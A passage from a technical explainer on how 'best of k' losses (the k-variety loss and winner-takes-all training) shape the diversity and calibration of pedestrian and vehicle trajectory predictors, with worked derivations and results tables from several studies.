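| 1 | 20 | 0.67 m | 1.41 m |
| 20 | 20 | 0.58 m | 1.18 m |

Making twenty guesses instead of one reduced the average error by 0.07 metres, and training with the k-variety loss reduced it by another 0.09. Without that loss, twenty guesses from the GAN were barely better than one guess from a plain LSTM, a much simpler model with an error of 0.70 metres. When Gupta and colleagues raised k further in both training and testing, accuracy kept improving, by 33 percent on average at k = 100.

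About 85 percent of the improvement from the second row to the third comes from two of the five parts, ETH and HOTEL. In UNIV, the k-variety loss raised the average error slightly, from 0.58 to 0.60 metres.

The larger problem is that the loss and the test score both count only the closest of 20 samples and ignore the other 19. The ablation shows that the set of predictions more often contains a good one with this loss, as intended, but it can't show whether the rest are any good. For this reason Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, warn against comparing models by this score alone, especially when only some of them were trained on it.

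The table has no row for a model trained with 20 samples and tested with one, which would show how good a typical sample is. *TPPO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test, in which the number of test samples for Social GAN was gradually reduced. Social GAN's errors rose drastically as the number approached one. The errors of the paper's own model rose only gently, although it was trained with the same k-variety loss and the same 20 samples. The main difference in this comparison was the noise. In TPPO, a small network estimates 12 of the 16 noise components from the person's positions, speeds and accelerations, and only the remaining four are purely random. So the k-variety loss allows a model to produce many poor samples but doesn't make them inevitable.

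### Choosing k

Studies have used very different values of k: 2 for Fan and colleagues' shapes, 10 for the Stanford Drone videos, and 20 for most pedestrian predictors. A small k leaves the model close to the averaging problem that the loss was meant to solve. How close depends on whether the loss uses plain distance, as Gupta and colleagues write it, or squared distance, as Kothari and Alahi do.

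Take the lamp post again, and suppose a generator sends a share *p* of its predictions into the post and divides the rest evenly between left and right. The expected loss with squared distance is

$$\Big(\frac{1+p}{2}\Big)^{k}+3\Big(\frac{1-p}{2}\Big)^{k}$$

At k = 1 the expected loss is smallest when every prediction hits the post. The share of predictions hitting the post that minimizes the loss falls to one half at k = 2, 18 percent at k = 4 and 3 percent at k = 20. A prediction on the wrong side has a squared error of 4 and one at the post has a squared error of 1, so a few predictions in the middle reduce the loss when no draw lands on the correct side. With plain distance this reduction is too small to justify placing any predictions in the middle, and the best share is zero for every k above 1.

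A very large k also causes problems. Thiede and Brahma trained a small network on artificial data in which each input has two clusters of possible outputs. When they used 128 samples from the start, training repeatedly got stuck in solutions that predicted the clusters farther from the centre poorly. Starting with a few samples and slowly increasing the number helped a great deal. They also found that a larger k favours a more spread-out distribution, which gives unlikely futures more weight than they have in reality.

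### A scene with four known futures

Real recordings can't show whether the unused samples are plausible, but the Forking Paths simulator data can, at least roughly. In Zara01, the scene where Social GAN's adversarial objective led to mode collapse, Kothari and Alahi also tested a model trained with the k-variety loss. The scene has no physical obstacles, so only other people limit where the pedestrian can go. The researchers set k = 4 because the scene has four main modes. The models observed 3.2 seconds and predicted the next 5.2.

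The model trained with the k-variety loss spread its predictions almost evenly over the whole area, including the gaps between the four modes, which is the opposite of mode collapse. Kothari and Alahi attribute this to the lack of any penalty for bad samples. The small k may also have contributed. With four draws for four modes, even a perfect generator misses the recorded mode about a third of the time, and under squared distance a prediction between two modes then limits the error. The loss may therefore have rewarded some of the spread, and a larger k might have reduced it.

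Kothari and Alahi's visual comparison covered only one scene and one value of k, and they did not measure how many predictions fell outside the modes. The result agrees with what the formula implies, but it gives little indication of how severe the problem is in other scenes or in models that combine the k-variety loss with other terms.

### The best sample for each person, or for the whole scene

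When a model predicts several people at once, the loss can take the minimum for each person, as the marginal score does, or for the whole scene, as the joint score does. Gupta and colleagues describe drawing k outputs "for each scene", but their formula takes the minimum for each person.

Suppose a couple is walking side by side towards the lamp post, and in the recording both pass it on the left. The model draws two scenes. In one, she goes left and he goes right, and in the other, the reverse. The per-person loss is zero because each person has a perfect prediction in one of the scenes, even though both scenes separate the couple. The per-scene loss, which adds up both people's distances before choosing the better scene, is 2 metres because one person is on the wrong side in each scene.

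The per-person version thus also doesn't penalize predictions that are each plausible but don't fit together. To test whether the per-scene version helps, Weng and colleagues added it to the training of two existing pedestrian predictors, AgentFormer and View Vertically, without changing the networks. On ETH/UCY, AgentFormer trained this way had joint errors 7 percent lower than the best earlier result and 16 percent fewer collisions. For View Vertically, they report lower joint errors but no such improvement in collisions.

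Weng and colleagues kept the per-person term alongside the new per-scene one, which makes sense for crowded scenes. If ten people each choose independently between two options, they can produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 draws will rarely include one that is right for everybody. The per-scene minimum then selects the least wrong scene. Training pulls all ten people in it towards the recording, including those who had taken a different but plausible option, which brings back some of the averaging.

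AgentFormer's training also includes a term that penalises predictions for being close to each other. This term increases variety directly, but like the k-variety loss, it does not measure whether the more distant predictions are possible.

The per-person approach has continued since this work. *Coherent Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting in Team Sports with CausalTraj* (2025) reports that many existing methods still generate each player's trajectories independently, without grouping them into scenes.

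## Does the loss teach the model how likely each future is?

The k-variety loss usually doesn't teach the model how likely each future is. Of the k samples, only the one closest to the true trajectory counts. Once a common future is almost certain to get a sample, another sample of it adds little, and a sample of a rarer future can lower the loss more. The model therefore tends to predict rare futures too often, by an amount that depends on k, how far apart the futures are, and how many independent ways a trajectory can vary.

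### Two possible outcomes

Suppose 90 percent of cars with a given past go straight on at a junction and 10 percent turn. The generator can output only these two trajectories, which lie a distance *L* apart, and a share *q* of its samples are turns. If the car went straight, the loss is *L* when all k samples are turns, which has probability *q*ᵏ. If the car turned, the loss is *L* when all k samples go straight. The expected loss is

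$$L\,\big[\,0.9\,q^{k}+0.1\,(1-q)^{k}\,\big]$$

For k above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

The table shows the best share of turns, for this junction and for one where only 1 percent of cars turn.

| True chance of a turn | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 39% | 47% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 29% | 44% |

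With one sample, the best model never predicts a turn. With 20 samples, a model that predicted turns at the true rate of 10 percent would miss 12 percent of the turning cars, because 0.9²⁰ is 0.12. Predicting turns more often removes nearly all of these misses and barely increases the loss when the car goes straight.

In theory, one could reverse the formula and recover the true chance from the learned share. At k = 20 this does not work in practice, because true chances of 10 percent and 1 percent give learned shares only three percentage points apart. The loss also barely steers training towards 47 percent. If the trajectories are 10 metres apart, the expected loss is below one millimetre for every *q* between 30 and 63 percent.

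The exact match at k = 2 holds only for two outcomes. With three outcomes that are equally far apart and have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the model that minimizes the loss at k = 2 gives them 67, 33 and 0 percent of its samples. At k = 20, it gives them 36, 34 and 30 percent. A small k can therefore make the model miss rare outcomes, while a large k makes the outcomes look almost equally likely.

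### The square-root theorem

Real drivers' trajectories vary continuously, so an extra sample in a common region still brings the nearest sample slightly closer to the recorded trajectory and reduces the loss. This limits how far the loss flattens the predicted distribution.

Thiede and Brahma proved a theorem for this case. If k is large and the true density $p_{\text{data}}$ is smooth and confined to a finite range, the generator's best density is approximately

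$$p_g(y)\ \propto\ \sqrt{p_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

An outcome with a hundred times the density of another then receives only ten times as many samples. The proof covers outcomes that are a single number, such as a position along a line.

1. Divide the line into small bins of equal width, and treat both densities as constant within each bin.
2. Let $P_i$ be the share of samples in bin *i*. The bin receives about $kP_i$ of the k samples. Assume it receives exactly that many, and ignore samples in other bins.
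3. Work out the expected distance from a recorded outcome to the nearest sample in its bin. If the bin has half-width ε, one sample lies more than *r* from an outcome at the centre with probability 1 − *r*/ε. All *z* samples lie farther away than *r* with probability (1 − *r*/ε)ᶻ. Integrating over *r* gives ε/(*z* + 1), which for many samples is close to ε/($kP_i$). Outcomes near the edge add a correction that vanishes as k grows.
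4. Weight each bin by its true probability $T_i$. The total loss is proportional to the sum of $T_i/P_i$.
5. Minimise this sum while keeping the shares $P_i$ equal to 1 in total. With a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for minimising under such a constraint, the condition is that $T_i/P_i^2$ has the same value in every bin. So $P_i$ is proportional to the square root of $T_i$.

For example, the true future might lie in one of two equally wide regions, with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. A generator that samples the regions with these probabilities has a loss proportional to 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. Under the square-root rule, it samples them with probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, and the loss falls to 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6.

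Thiede and Brahma checked the result numerically on a normal distribution. They drew 50,000 outcomes from it, raised its density to various powers, and compared each outcome with the closest of 256 samples from each resulting distribution. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the loss was lowest at a power of one half.

The second step of the proof removes the possibility that a region receives no sample, which was the only source of loss at the junction. This affects the result when modes lie far apart. Suppose the two outcomes are strips one metre wide and ten metres apart, with positions spread evenly within each. At k = 20 the best share for the 10 percent strip is about 30 percent, between the 47 percent for exact points and the 25 percent that the square root gives. It approaches 25 percent only as k grows further. A share of 30 percent corresponds to an exponent just under 0.4, so separate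 modes can evidently push the exponent below one half, which Thiede and Brahma treat as the lowest possible value.

### More than one dimension

A trajectory consists of many numbers, so the one-dimensional proof does not apply directly. Thiede and Brahma note that their result extends to more dimensions if the expected distance to the nearest of the k samples shrinks in proportion to 1/k. For ordinary distance, that condition holds only in one dimension.

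In *d* dimensions, the number of samples within a small radius *r* of an outcome *y* is about $k\,p_g(y)\,r^d$, up to a constant. The nearest sample lies roughly where this number reaches one, so its distance is proportional to $(k\,p_g(y))^{-1/d}$. If the loss uses the distance to the power *s*, the quantity to minimise is

$$\int p_{\text{data}}(y)\;p_g(y)^{-s/d}\,dy$$

The same Lagrange condition as before now gives

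$$p_g(y)\ \propto\ p_{\text{data}}(y)^{\,d/(d+s)}$$

With plain distance (*s* = 1), the exponent is *d*/(*d* + 1). It is one half for *d* = 1 and approaches 1, which would give the true density, as *d* grows. The table shows the exponents and the share of samples that a mode with a 10 percent chance would receive if there were two modes covering regions of the same size and k were very large. A pedestrian forecast of 12 positions has 24 coordinates, so *d* = 24.

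| Dimensions | Exponent, plain distance | Share of the 10% mode | Exponent, squared distance | Share of the 10% mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.33 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 19% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 12% | 0.83 | 14% |
| 24 | 0.96 | 11% | 0.92 | 12% |

These exponents agree with a much older result, Zador's theorem, published in 1982. It concerns quantisation, which means representing a distribution by a limited number of points. The theorem describes the best placement of *n* fixed points when the error for each outcome is its distance to the nearest point, raised to the power *s*. As *n* grows, the density of the points approaches the true density raised to the power *d*/(*d* + *s*). The k-variety loss draws its points at random instead of placing them optimally. This makes the distance to the nearest point larger but does not change how that distance shrinks as the density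 of points rises.

Thiede and Brahma do not mention Zador's theorem, and one of their experiments conflicts with it. They repeated the numerical search with a ten-dimensional normal distribution and found, to their surprise, that the best exponent was close to one half even for small k. According to Zador's theorem, it should approach 10/11 for large k. For a normal distribution, an exponent of one half makes the samples 41 percent more spread out than the data, compared with 5 percent for an exponent of 10/11.

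For small k the mismatch is worse. The best place for a single sample is the centre of the distribution, in any number of dimensions, so the exponent has to start high. *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026) studies the quantity that the k-variety loss minimises, the expected distance to the nearest of *n* independent random points. When the points lie on a sphere around the centre and the loss uses squared distance, the paper derives an exact formula for the best radius. This radius is always smaller than the average distance of the data from the centre, so the best samples are less spread out than the data. For ten dimensions and 256 samples, it is about 77 percent of that average. The paper's numerical results for normally distributed samples are similar. The ten-dimensional result of 2019 is therefore probably an artefact,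 though the 2019 paper describes the experiment too briefly to identify the cause. That result is weak support for applying the square root to whole trajectories.

### Twenty samples of a smooth path

Zador's theorem applies to very large numbers of samples, but a predictor draws about 20. Halving the distance to the nearest sample takes four times as many samples in two dimensions and 2²⁴ times as many, about 17 million, in 24 dimensions.

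If a pedestrian's 24 coordinates varied independently, 20 samples would be far too few for the theorem to apply. Under the formula for squared distance, the samples would lie at about 38 percent of the data's average distance from the centre. This pull toward the centre is a milder form of the averaging that the k-variety loss was meant to prevent. Plain distance should behave similarly, since Pronzato and Zhigljavsky show that the best radius depends less on the power to which the distance is raised as the number of dimensions grows.

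With few samples, the best distribution may not be any power of the true density. For data spread evenly through a ball, Pronzato and Zhigljavsky found that the best sampler puts every point on a single sphere inside the ball, leaving the middle empty. In numerical calculations, this remains the best solution until the number of samples reaches about 2ᵈ⁺¹, or roughly 500 in eight dimensions. Raising such a distribution to a power cannot recover the even spread.

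The coordinates of a real path do not vary independently. If someone walks at a steady pace in a steady direction, their speed and heading almost entirely determine their 12 future positions. The relevant *d* is then nearer to 2 than to 24, and 20 samples can cover the possibilities reasonably well. The relevant *d* also differs between modes, so a single exponent cannot describe them all. A pedestrian who stays at the kerb hardly varies and resembles one of the exact points in the junction example, while one who sets off can vary in speed, direction and timing.

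For the usual values of k, the two-outcome formula probably predicts how samples divide between separate modes better than the power laws do. The power laws are more useful for predicting the spread within a mode, if its paths vary in only one or two ways.

Pronzato and Zhigljavsky prove that, for any data, the expected loss is a convex function of the sampling distribution. The problem of choosing a distribution therefore has no local minima worse than the global minimum. When training gets stuck, as it did when Thiede and Brahma used 128 samples from the start, the difficulty comes from the network and its training.

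### Correcting the learned density

If a model has learned the square root of the true density, squaring the learned density should recover the true one. Thiede and Brahma describe a simple way to sample from the squared density, which is to draw two samples from the model, keep one if they are very close together, and otherwise start again. The probability that two independent samples fall in the same small region is the square of that region's probability, so the accepted samples follow the squared density. In many dimensions, however, two samples are almost never close enough to be accepted.

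They first tried the correction on their small network, which outputs a single number and was trained on artificial data. Squaring reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned and true distributions from 0.128 to 0.019. This is good evidence that a trained network can approach the predicted optimum in the setting the proof covers.

For trajectories, they used a less direct method. At each future time step, they drew 1,000 samples from the model, estimated the density of the predicted positions on a map, and raised that density to the power that gave the recorded positions the highest likelihood. A path planner may need only this map of where a road user could be at each moment, but the method discards how positions at different moments are related.

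The first test used NGSIM, recordings of vehicles on a half-kilometre stretch of I-80 in California. An LSTM model trained with 100 samples predicted three positions over 4.8 seconds. The best single power for all three was 2.00. The average log-likelihood on held-out data changed as follows; values closer to zero are better.

| Time step | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.48 | −5.28 |
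| 2 | −5.46 | −5.13 |
| 3 | −5.50 | −5.12 |

The correction typically raised the density at the recorded position by 22 to 46 percent. A power of 2 matches the one-dimensional theorem, which makes sense if highway traffic varies mainly in speed. The result shows that this model spread its predictions too widely. It is weaker evidence that the k-variety loss was the cause, because sharpening would help any model that is too spread out, and Thiede and Brahma did not apply the correction to a model trained with a different loss.

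The correction worked less well for Social GAN. On Zara1, one of the recordings in ETH/UCY, the best power was 2.50 for the first predicted position, which improved the log-likelihood from −5.57 to −5.24, and 1.63 for the second, which improved it from −5.87 to −5.77. From the third position on, the best power was below 1, so sharpening the density made it worse. The correction also failed on the harder pedestrian recordings. Thiede and Brahma suspect that too many of the recorded positions lie where the model predicts almost nothing. No power can correct the frequencies if the predictions are in the wrong places. Even on Zara1, the correction works for only two of the 12 positions in a forecast, or 0.8 seconds, so it is of little practical use.

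### Adding an adversarial loss

Social GAN also uses an adversarial loss, whose ideal solution is the true density, so this loss counteracts the flattening. At the junction where 10 percent of cars turn, suppose the generator predicts a turn in 47 percent of its samples. The best discriminator then scores a turn 0.18 and a straight path 0.63, because turns are far more common among the predictions than among the recordings. The adversarial loss therefore shifts samples from turning to going straight.

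The balance between the two losses depends on their weights. If the trajectories lie 10 metres apart, k is 20, and the generator minimises the unweighted sum of the original GAN objective and the k-variety loss in metres, the share of turns that minimises this sum is about 19 percent. That is much closer to the true rate than 47 percent, but still almost twice as high as it should be. A larger weight on the adversarial loss would reduce the share further.

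This calculation assumes the best possible discriminator, which training seldom reaches. The power of 2.50 for Social GAN's first predicted position suggests that its density there was still too spread out despite the discriminator. There is also no fixed correction for a model trained with both losses because, as Thiede and Brahma point out, squaring a density that is already close to the true one moves it away again.

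### Learning the probabilities separately

Another solution is to stop using the number of samples as a measure of probability. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, use a winner-takes-all loss, which counts only the smallest error among a fixed set of k outputs. The outputs divide the possible futures into Voronoi cells, each containing the futures that are closer to its output than to any other.

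The network also produces a score between 0 and 1 for each output. In training, the target for a score is 1 if the recorded future fell into that output's cell and 0 otherwise. A cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting probabilities, is lowest when each score equals the true probability of its cell. At the junction, a model with two outputs would place one on each trajectory and learn scores of 0.9 and 0.1. With many outputs, their placement still follows Zador's theorem, so rare regions contain more outputs than they would if outputs were placed in proportion to probability, but those outputs receive lower scores.

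Scores alone give a probability for each cell, not a density within it. The Voronoi estimator fills each cell with a smooth bump around its output, cut off at the cell's boundary:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j(x)\,\frac{\phi_h\big(y-f_j(x)\big)}{V_j(x)}\,\mathbb 1\big[y\in \text{cell}_j(x)\big]$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is an output, $\gamma_j(x)$ is its score, and $\phi_h$ is a bump of width *h*, such as a normal density. $V_j(x)$ is the part of the bump's volume inside the cell, and dividing by it gives each cell exactly the probability in its score. Without the cut-off, a wide bump would put some probability in neighbouring cells. To draw a sample, one picks a cell according to the scores and then draws from its bump until a draw falls inside the cell.

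Letzelter and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true distribution as the number of outputs grows, whatever the width *h*. The cells shrink as outputs are added, so any region of futures consists almost entirely of whole cells, whose probabilities are correct. The proof assumes that the possible futures form a bounded set, that the density is smooth and nowhere zero, and that training has found the global minimum of both losses. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a large network. The assumption that the density is nowhere zero also fits traffic poorly, because some futures, such as a car driving through a building, do not happen.

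In tests on four artificial two-dimensional datasets, the average squared distance to the nearest output came close to Zador's prediction, particularly with many outputs. This suggests that training can get near the global minimum in simple cases. On ten standard regression datasets, with five outputs for each, the density estimates were competitive but not always better than the alternatives. The negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 2.42 on protein data, compared with 2.83 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. On naval engine data the ensemble did better, with −5.63 compared with −3.52.

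The cut-off mattered most when the bumps were wide. When a model with 25 outputs estimated the direction of a sound from a recording, the Voronoi estimator scored 1.15 with narrow bumps and 1.22 with wide ones. Without the cut-off, the scores were 1.23 and 2.09.

All these tests had outputs of one or two dimensions, and none involved trajectories. In 24 dimensions, a handful of cells would each contain many different paths, and the density within each cell would depend mostly on the shape of the bump. The cell probabilities could still be useful even if the cells are large, but they require a fixed set of outputs for each observed past. Social GAN draws new samples every time, so its cells change with each draw and it has no fixed outputs to assign probabilities to. Many vehicle predictors have a fixed set and train a probability for each output, although these probabilities are not always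 reliable.

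## How do current vehicle predictors use the same idea?

Many current vehicle predictors use a winner-takes-all loss, which replaces the random samples of the k-variety loss with k fixed network outputs. The network computes all k trajectories and their probabilities in one pass. Because every scene uses the same k outputs, each output can specialise in one kind of future.

### The loss

Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, trained a vehicle predictor this way at Uber. For a past *x*, let $f_1(x),\dots,f_k(x)$ be the output trajectories and $p_1(x),\dots,p_k(x)$ their probabilities, which add up to 1. If $j^*$ is the output closest to the recorded future *y*, the loss is

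$$\mathcal L=-\log p_{j^*}(x)+\alpha\,\lVert y-f_{j^*}(x)\rVert$$

The distance here is the average over all predicted positions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Cui and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose a model gives a car a probability of 0.5 of going straight, 0.3 of turning left and 0.2 of turning right, and the car turns left. The distance term moves only the left-turn trajectory towards the recorded one. The other term, a cross-entropy loss, raises the probability of a left turn and lowers the other two.

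The training data came from 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. Six seconds ahead, a model with one output was off by 4.14 metres, and one with three outputs by 2.31 metres. The second figure counts only the best of the outputs with a probability of at least 20 percent, so the extra guesses explain some of the improvement. They don't explain all of it, because another model with three outputs, trained on the distances of all three weighted by their probabilities, was still off by 4.13 metres, and only one of its outputs had learned anything useful.

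With four outputs, the error rose to 2.51 metres. The model now split "straight on" into a fast and a slow version. Splitting a manoeuvre lowers the probability of each part, so the 20 percent limit may have excluded some good predictions.

Cui and colleagues also tried choosing the winner by the direction of its end point, because a slow right turn can be closer in metres to a straight path than to a fast right turn. They report that this improved predictions of turns, but their results show an improvement only for the model with three outputs, where the error for right turns fell from 5.42 to 5.17 metres. With two or four outputs, predictions of turns became slightly less accurate.

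### From Uber's model to 2026

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, credit Waymo's MultiPath (2019) with introducing the winner-takes-all rule to this field, although Cui and colleagues had used it a year earlier. MultiPath predicts a Gaussian distribution around each future position instead of a single point. The distance in the loss then becomes a negative log-probability:

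$$\mathcal L=-\log p_{j^*}(x)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \mathcal N\big(y_t\mid f_{j^*,t}(x),\,\Sigma_{j^*,t}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density and $\Sigma_{j^*,t}$ describes its width and direction at step *t*. Two widely used transformer models from 2022, MTR and Waymo's Wayformer, train with this kind of loss. Both usually predict 64 trajectories, and a further step reduces these to the five or six that a benchmark allows.

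The predictor in *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) still uses the same rule. It picks six trajectories from a bank of 4,096 typical ones and adjusts them to the scene. In training, the main loss moves only the closest of the six towards the recorded trajectory, and a cross-entropy term raises the probability of that one.

On the Argoverse 2 test set, the best of the new model's six predictions ended 1.33 metres from the truth on average, compared with 1.43 metres for an earlier model, HPTR. The two models tie at 2.03 on another score, which adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to the final error, where *p* is the probability of the best prediction. The new model's average penalty is therefore 0.70. Equal probabilities for all six predictions would give a penalty of 0.69, so by this measure the learned probabilities were no better than equal ones. Vivekanandan and colleagues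 attribute this weakness to poor calibration, meaning that the probabilities don't match how often the predictions are right.

### Why one manoeuvre takes up many outputs

Wu and colleagues trace uninformative probabilities to the winner-takes-all rule itself. They show that it makes training behave like k-means clustering, as multiple choice learning already did. Let $C_j$ be the set of recordings for which output *j* is the closest. If this assignment stays fixed, setting the derivative of the Gaussian loss to zero gives

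$$f_j=\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}y_i$$

The best trajectory for each output is the average of the recordings assigned to it. Moving the outputs to these averages then changes which recordings are assigned to each output, as in k-means. The derivation assumes that all the recordings have the same past, but a real network has to approximate the averages from recordings whose pasts are only similar.

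k-means places its centres where they reduce the total squared distance most, which often means dividing a large group into many parts. Suppose 90 percent of cars with a given past go straight, with their end points spread evenly along 40 metres of road. The other 10 percent turn, and their end points spread along 10 metres. The expected squared error is lowest when 54 of 64 outputs go straight and 10 turn. Each straight output then has a probability of 1.7 percent, and each turning output 1 percent.

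Keeping only the five most probable outputs would leave out the turn. All five would go straight, with a combined probability of only 8 percent, and they would cover less than 4 of the 40 metres. Tiny differences between the learned probabilities would determine which five remain.

The loss trains these probabilities only to estimate which output will be closest to the recording, and they are correct as such estimates. Cui and colleagues found that the probabilities predicted by their three-output model closely matched how often each output was closest. Problems arise when a selection step treats them as the probabilities of whole manoeuvres. Wu and colleagues also found that similar outputs can receive quite different probabilities, because a small change in the recorded path can change which output is closest.

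A standard Gaussian mixture model avoids choosing a winner. Its loss adds up the probability that every output gives to the recording:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mixture}}=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\big(y_t\mid f_{j,t}(x),\,\Sigma_{j,t}(x)\big)$$

According to Wu and colleagues, training a network directly on this loss often leads to mode collapse. The winner-takes-all rule prevents that, but it also divides up common manoeuvres.

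### Reducing 64 outputs to five

Wu and colleagues compared several ways to obtain five predictions, two of which they propose as corrections for models that are already trained.

One correction merges nearby outputs. It groups the 64 trajectories by end point and replaces each group with an average weighted by probability. It then regroups the trajectories around these averages until the groups stop changing.

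The other correction leaves the trajectories alone and retrains their probabilities with one step of expectation–maximisation, the standard method for fitting mixtures. The winner-takes-all rule assigns each recording entirely to one output. This step divides it among the outputs in proportion to

$$w_j\ \propto\ p_j(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\big(y_t\mid f_{j,t}(x),\,\Sigma_{j,t}(x)\big)$$

Suppose two equally probable outputs each predict one position, the first 0.4 metres and the second 0.5 metres from the recorded position, both with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The winner-takes-all rule assigns 100 percent to the nearer output, while this formula assigns 51 percent to the nearer and 49 percent to the other. With the formula, a ten-centimetre shift in the recorded position barely changes the training targets. Wu and colleagues trained a small additional network on these shares.

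The table gives their results for Wayformer.

| How the five predictions were obtained | nuScenes minFDE₅ | nuScenes miss rate | Waymo minFDE₅ | Waymo miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five most probable of 64 | 8.29 m | 71.2% | 10.99 m | 69.5% |
| most probable, skipping near-duplicates | 7.02 m | 63.7% | 10.78 m | 68.4% |
| five most probable after retraining the probabilities | 5.70 m | 65.1% | 10.37 m | 75.7% |
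| merging nearby outputs | 3.05 m | 62.7% | 4.97 m | 75.7% |
| training with five outputs from the start | 2.98 m | 58.4% | 3.71 m | 62.4% |

Merging the 64 trajectories reduced the final error on nuScenes by 63 percent without retraining, so they contained much better information than the five most probable ones alone. Correcting the probabilities helped less, probably because the five most probable trajectories can still be near-duplicates. Skipping near-duplicates should solve this, but Wu and colleagues counted two predictions as duplicates only if they ended within 1.2 metres of each other. A larger limit might have worked better.

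On the Waymo data, merging more than halved the final error but raised the miss rate from 69.5 to 75.7 percent. An average of several outputs is seldom very far from the recorded path, but it may be less precise than the best output in its group. If a group contains two different manoeuvres, the average can run between them, as a single prediction trained on squared error does.

Training with five outputs from the start gave the best results on both datasets for Wayformer and for EMP, a smaller predictor. For a version of MTR, merging was slightly better on nuScenes, with a final error of 2.85 metres compared with 2.94. Wu and colleagues recommend direct training when the number of predictions is known in advance, and merging when that number must stay adjustable and speed matters less.

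### Outputs that never win

One reason for using 64 outputs is that some may never learn. If an output's trajectory is never the closest to a recorded one, the loss never moves it towards a recording, while the cross-entropy term keeps lowering the output's probability. With the k-variety loss, every training step draws new noise, so no sample can be permanently left untrained.

In the lamp post example, where the pedestrian passes at −1 or +1, if the three outputs start at 0, 5 and 9, the output at 0 is closest in both cases and is the only one trained. With squared error and equally likely sides, the two cases pull it equally in opposite directions, so it stays at the post. The model keeps predicting a collision, although three outputs could cover both sides perfectly. In a real network, changes to the shared layers may still move the unused outputs, but the loss does not direct them towards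 useful predictions.

Several methods address this problem:

- **Anchors.** MultiPath ties each output to a typical trajectory, called an anchor, and picks the winner by the anchor closest to the recording. An output can then win however poor its current prediction is. MTR uses typical end points, which it finds by clustering the training data. A later model, EDA, lets the anchors change as it refines its predictions, because fixed ones may not fit the scene.
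- **Relaxed assignment.** The winner receives most of the weight in the loss, and the other outputs share the rest. At the lamp post, this draws the unused outputs towards the middle until one of them wins the right-hand side, which frees the original winner to move left. The third output, however, ends up at the post, because it is always pulled towards the average of both sides.
- **Evolving assignment.** Training begins by updating all the outputs, then only the closest few, and finally only the winner. The outputs learn roughly where the recordings lie before they specialise.

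When Vivekanandan and colleagues filled their anchor bank with randomly chosen trajectories, the predictions were much worse than with a bank built by clustering, and the model failed to learn which anchors to select. Even the clustered bank contained mostly vehicle movements and represented pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely.

Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024), in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning*, make the transition gradual. They point out that winner-takes-all training can settle on a solution arbitrarily far from the best one, as in the lamp post example. Their method starts by training all the outputs on each recording and slowly concentrates on the closest. The weight of output *j* is

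$$q_j=\frac{\exp(-d_j/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(-d_i/\tau)}$$

where $d_j$ is its squared distance from the recording and τ is a "temperature" that falls during training. For two outputs 0.4 and 2 metres away, the weights are 59 and 41 percent at τ = 10, and 98 and 2 percent at τ = 1. As τ approaches zero, only the winner counts. At high temperatures the outputs gather near the average, and they separate into groups as the temperature falls.

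Annealing also works for vehicle forecasting. MTR trained with annealing and six outputs had a minADE about 9 percent lower, and a miss rate about 37 percent lower, than MTR trained with 64 outputs and reduced to six afterwards. The two versions differ in both the training rule and the number of outputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from annealing.

### What more data, larger models and more samples add

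Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied how much scale alone improves a predictor at Waymo. They used 447,000 hours of human driving, almost 800 times the amount in the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Following the MotionLM design, their models divide the future into short steps and, at each step, predict a probability for every movement in a fixed list. Training uses a cross-entropy loss instead of a winner-takes-all loss, and raises the probability of the movement that each of eight road users actually made. Instead of having fixed outputs, the models draw one movement after another to produce a joint prediction for all eight.

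Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The loss fell steadily as the amount of computation *C* grew, roughly following a power law that levels off towards a constant. The best model size grew in proportion to $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples to $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

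For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data relative to its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model has to process a lot of it to learn the less common modes. The levelling-off may mean that the models were approaching the limit of what is predictable, but it may also be due to the limited data or the simplified description of each scene.

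The driving of other vehicles that the recording car observes is also useful training data. For learning to predict the recording car, ten miles of observed driving helped as much as two to three miles driven by that car. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so observed driving from other sources could be less useful per mile.

Larger training budgets also reduced minADE and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation, where the model drove a simulated car in 30-second runs. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The failure count therefore partly measures imitation, and a cautious but safe drive could count as a failure.

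Using three trained models, Baniodeh and colleagues then varied the number of sampled predictions from 8 to 1,024, always reducing them to six by clustering. More samples improved both the distance errors and mean average precision, a score that also depends on how well the probabilities rank the predictions. The gains eventually became small, after which a larger model gave better results for the same computing time.

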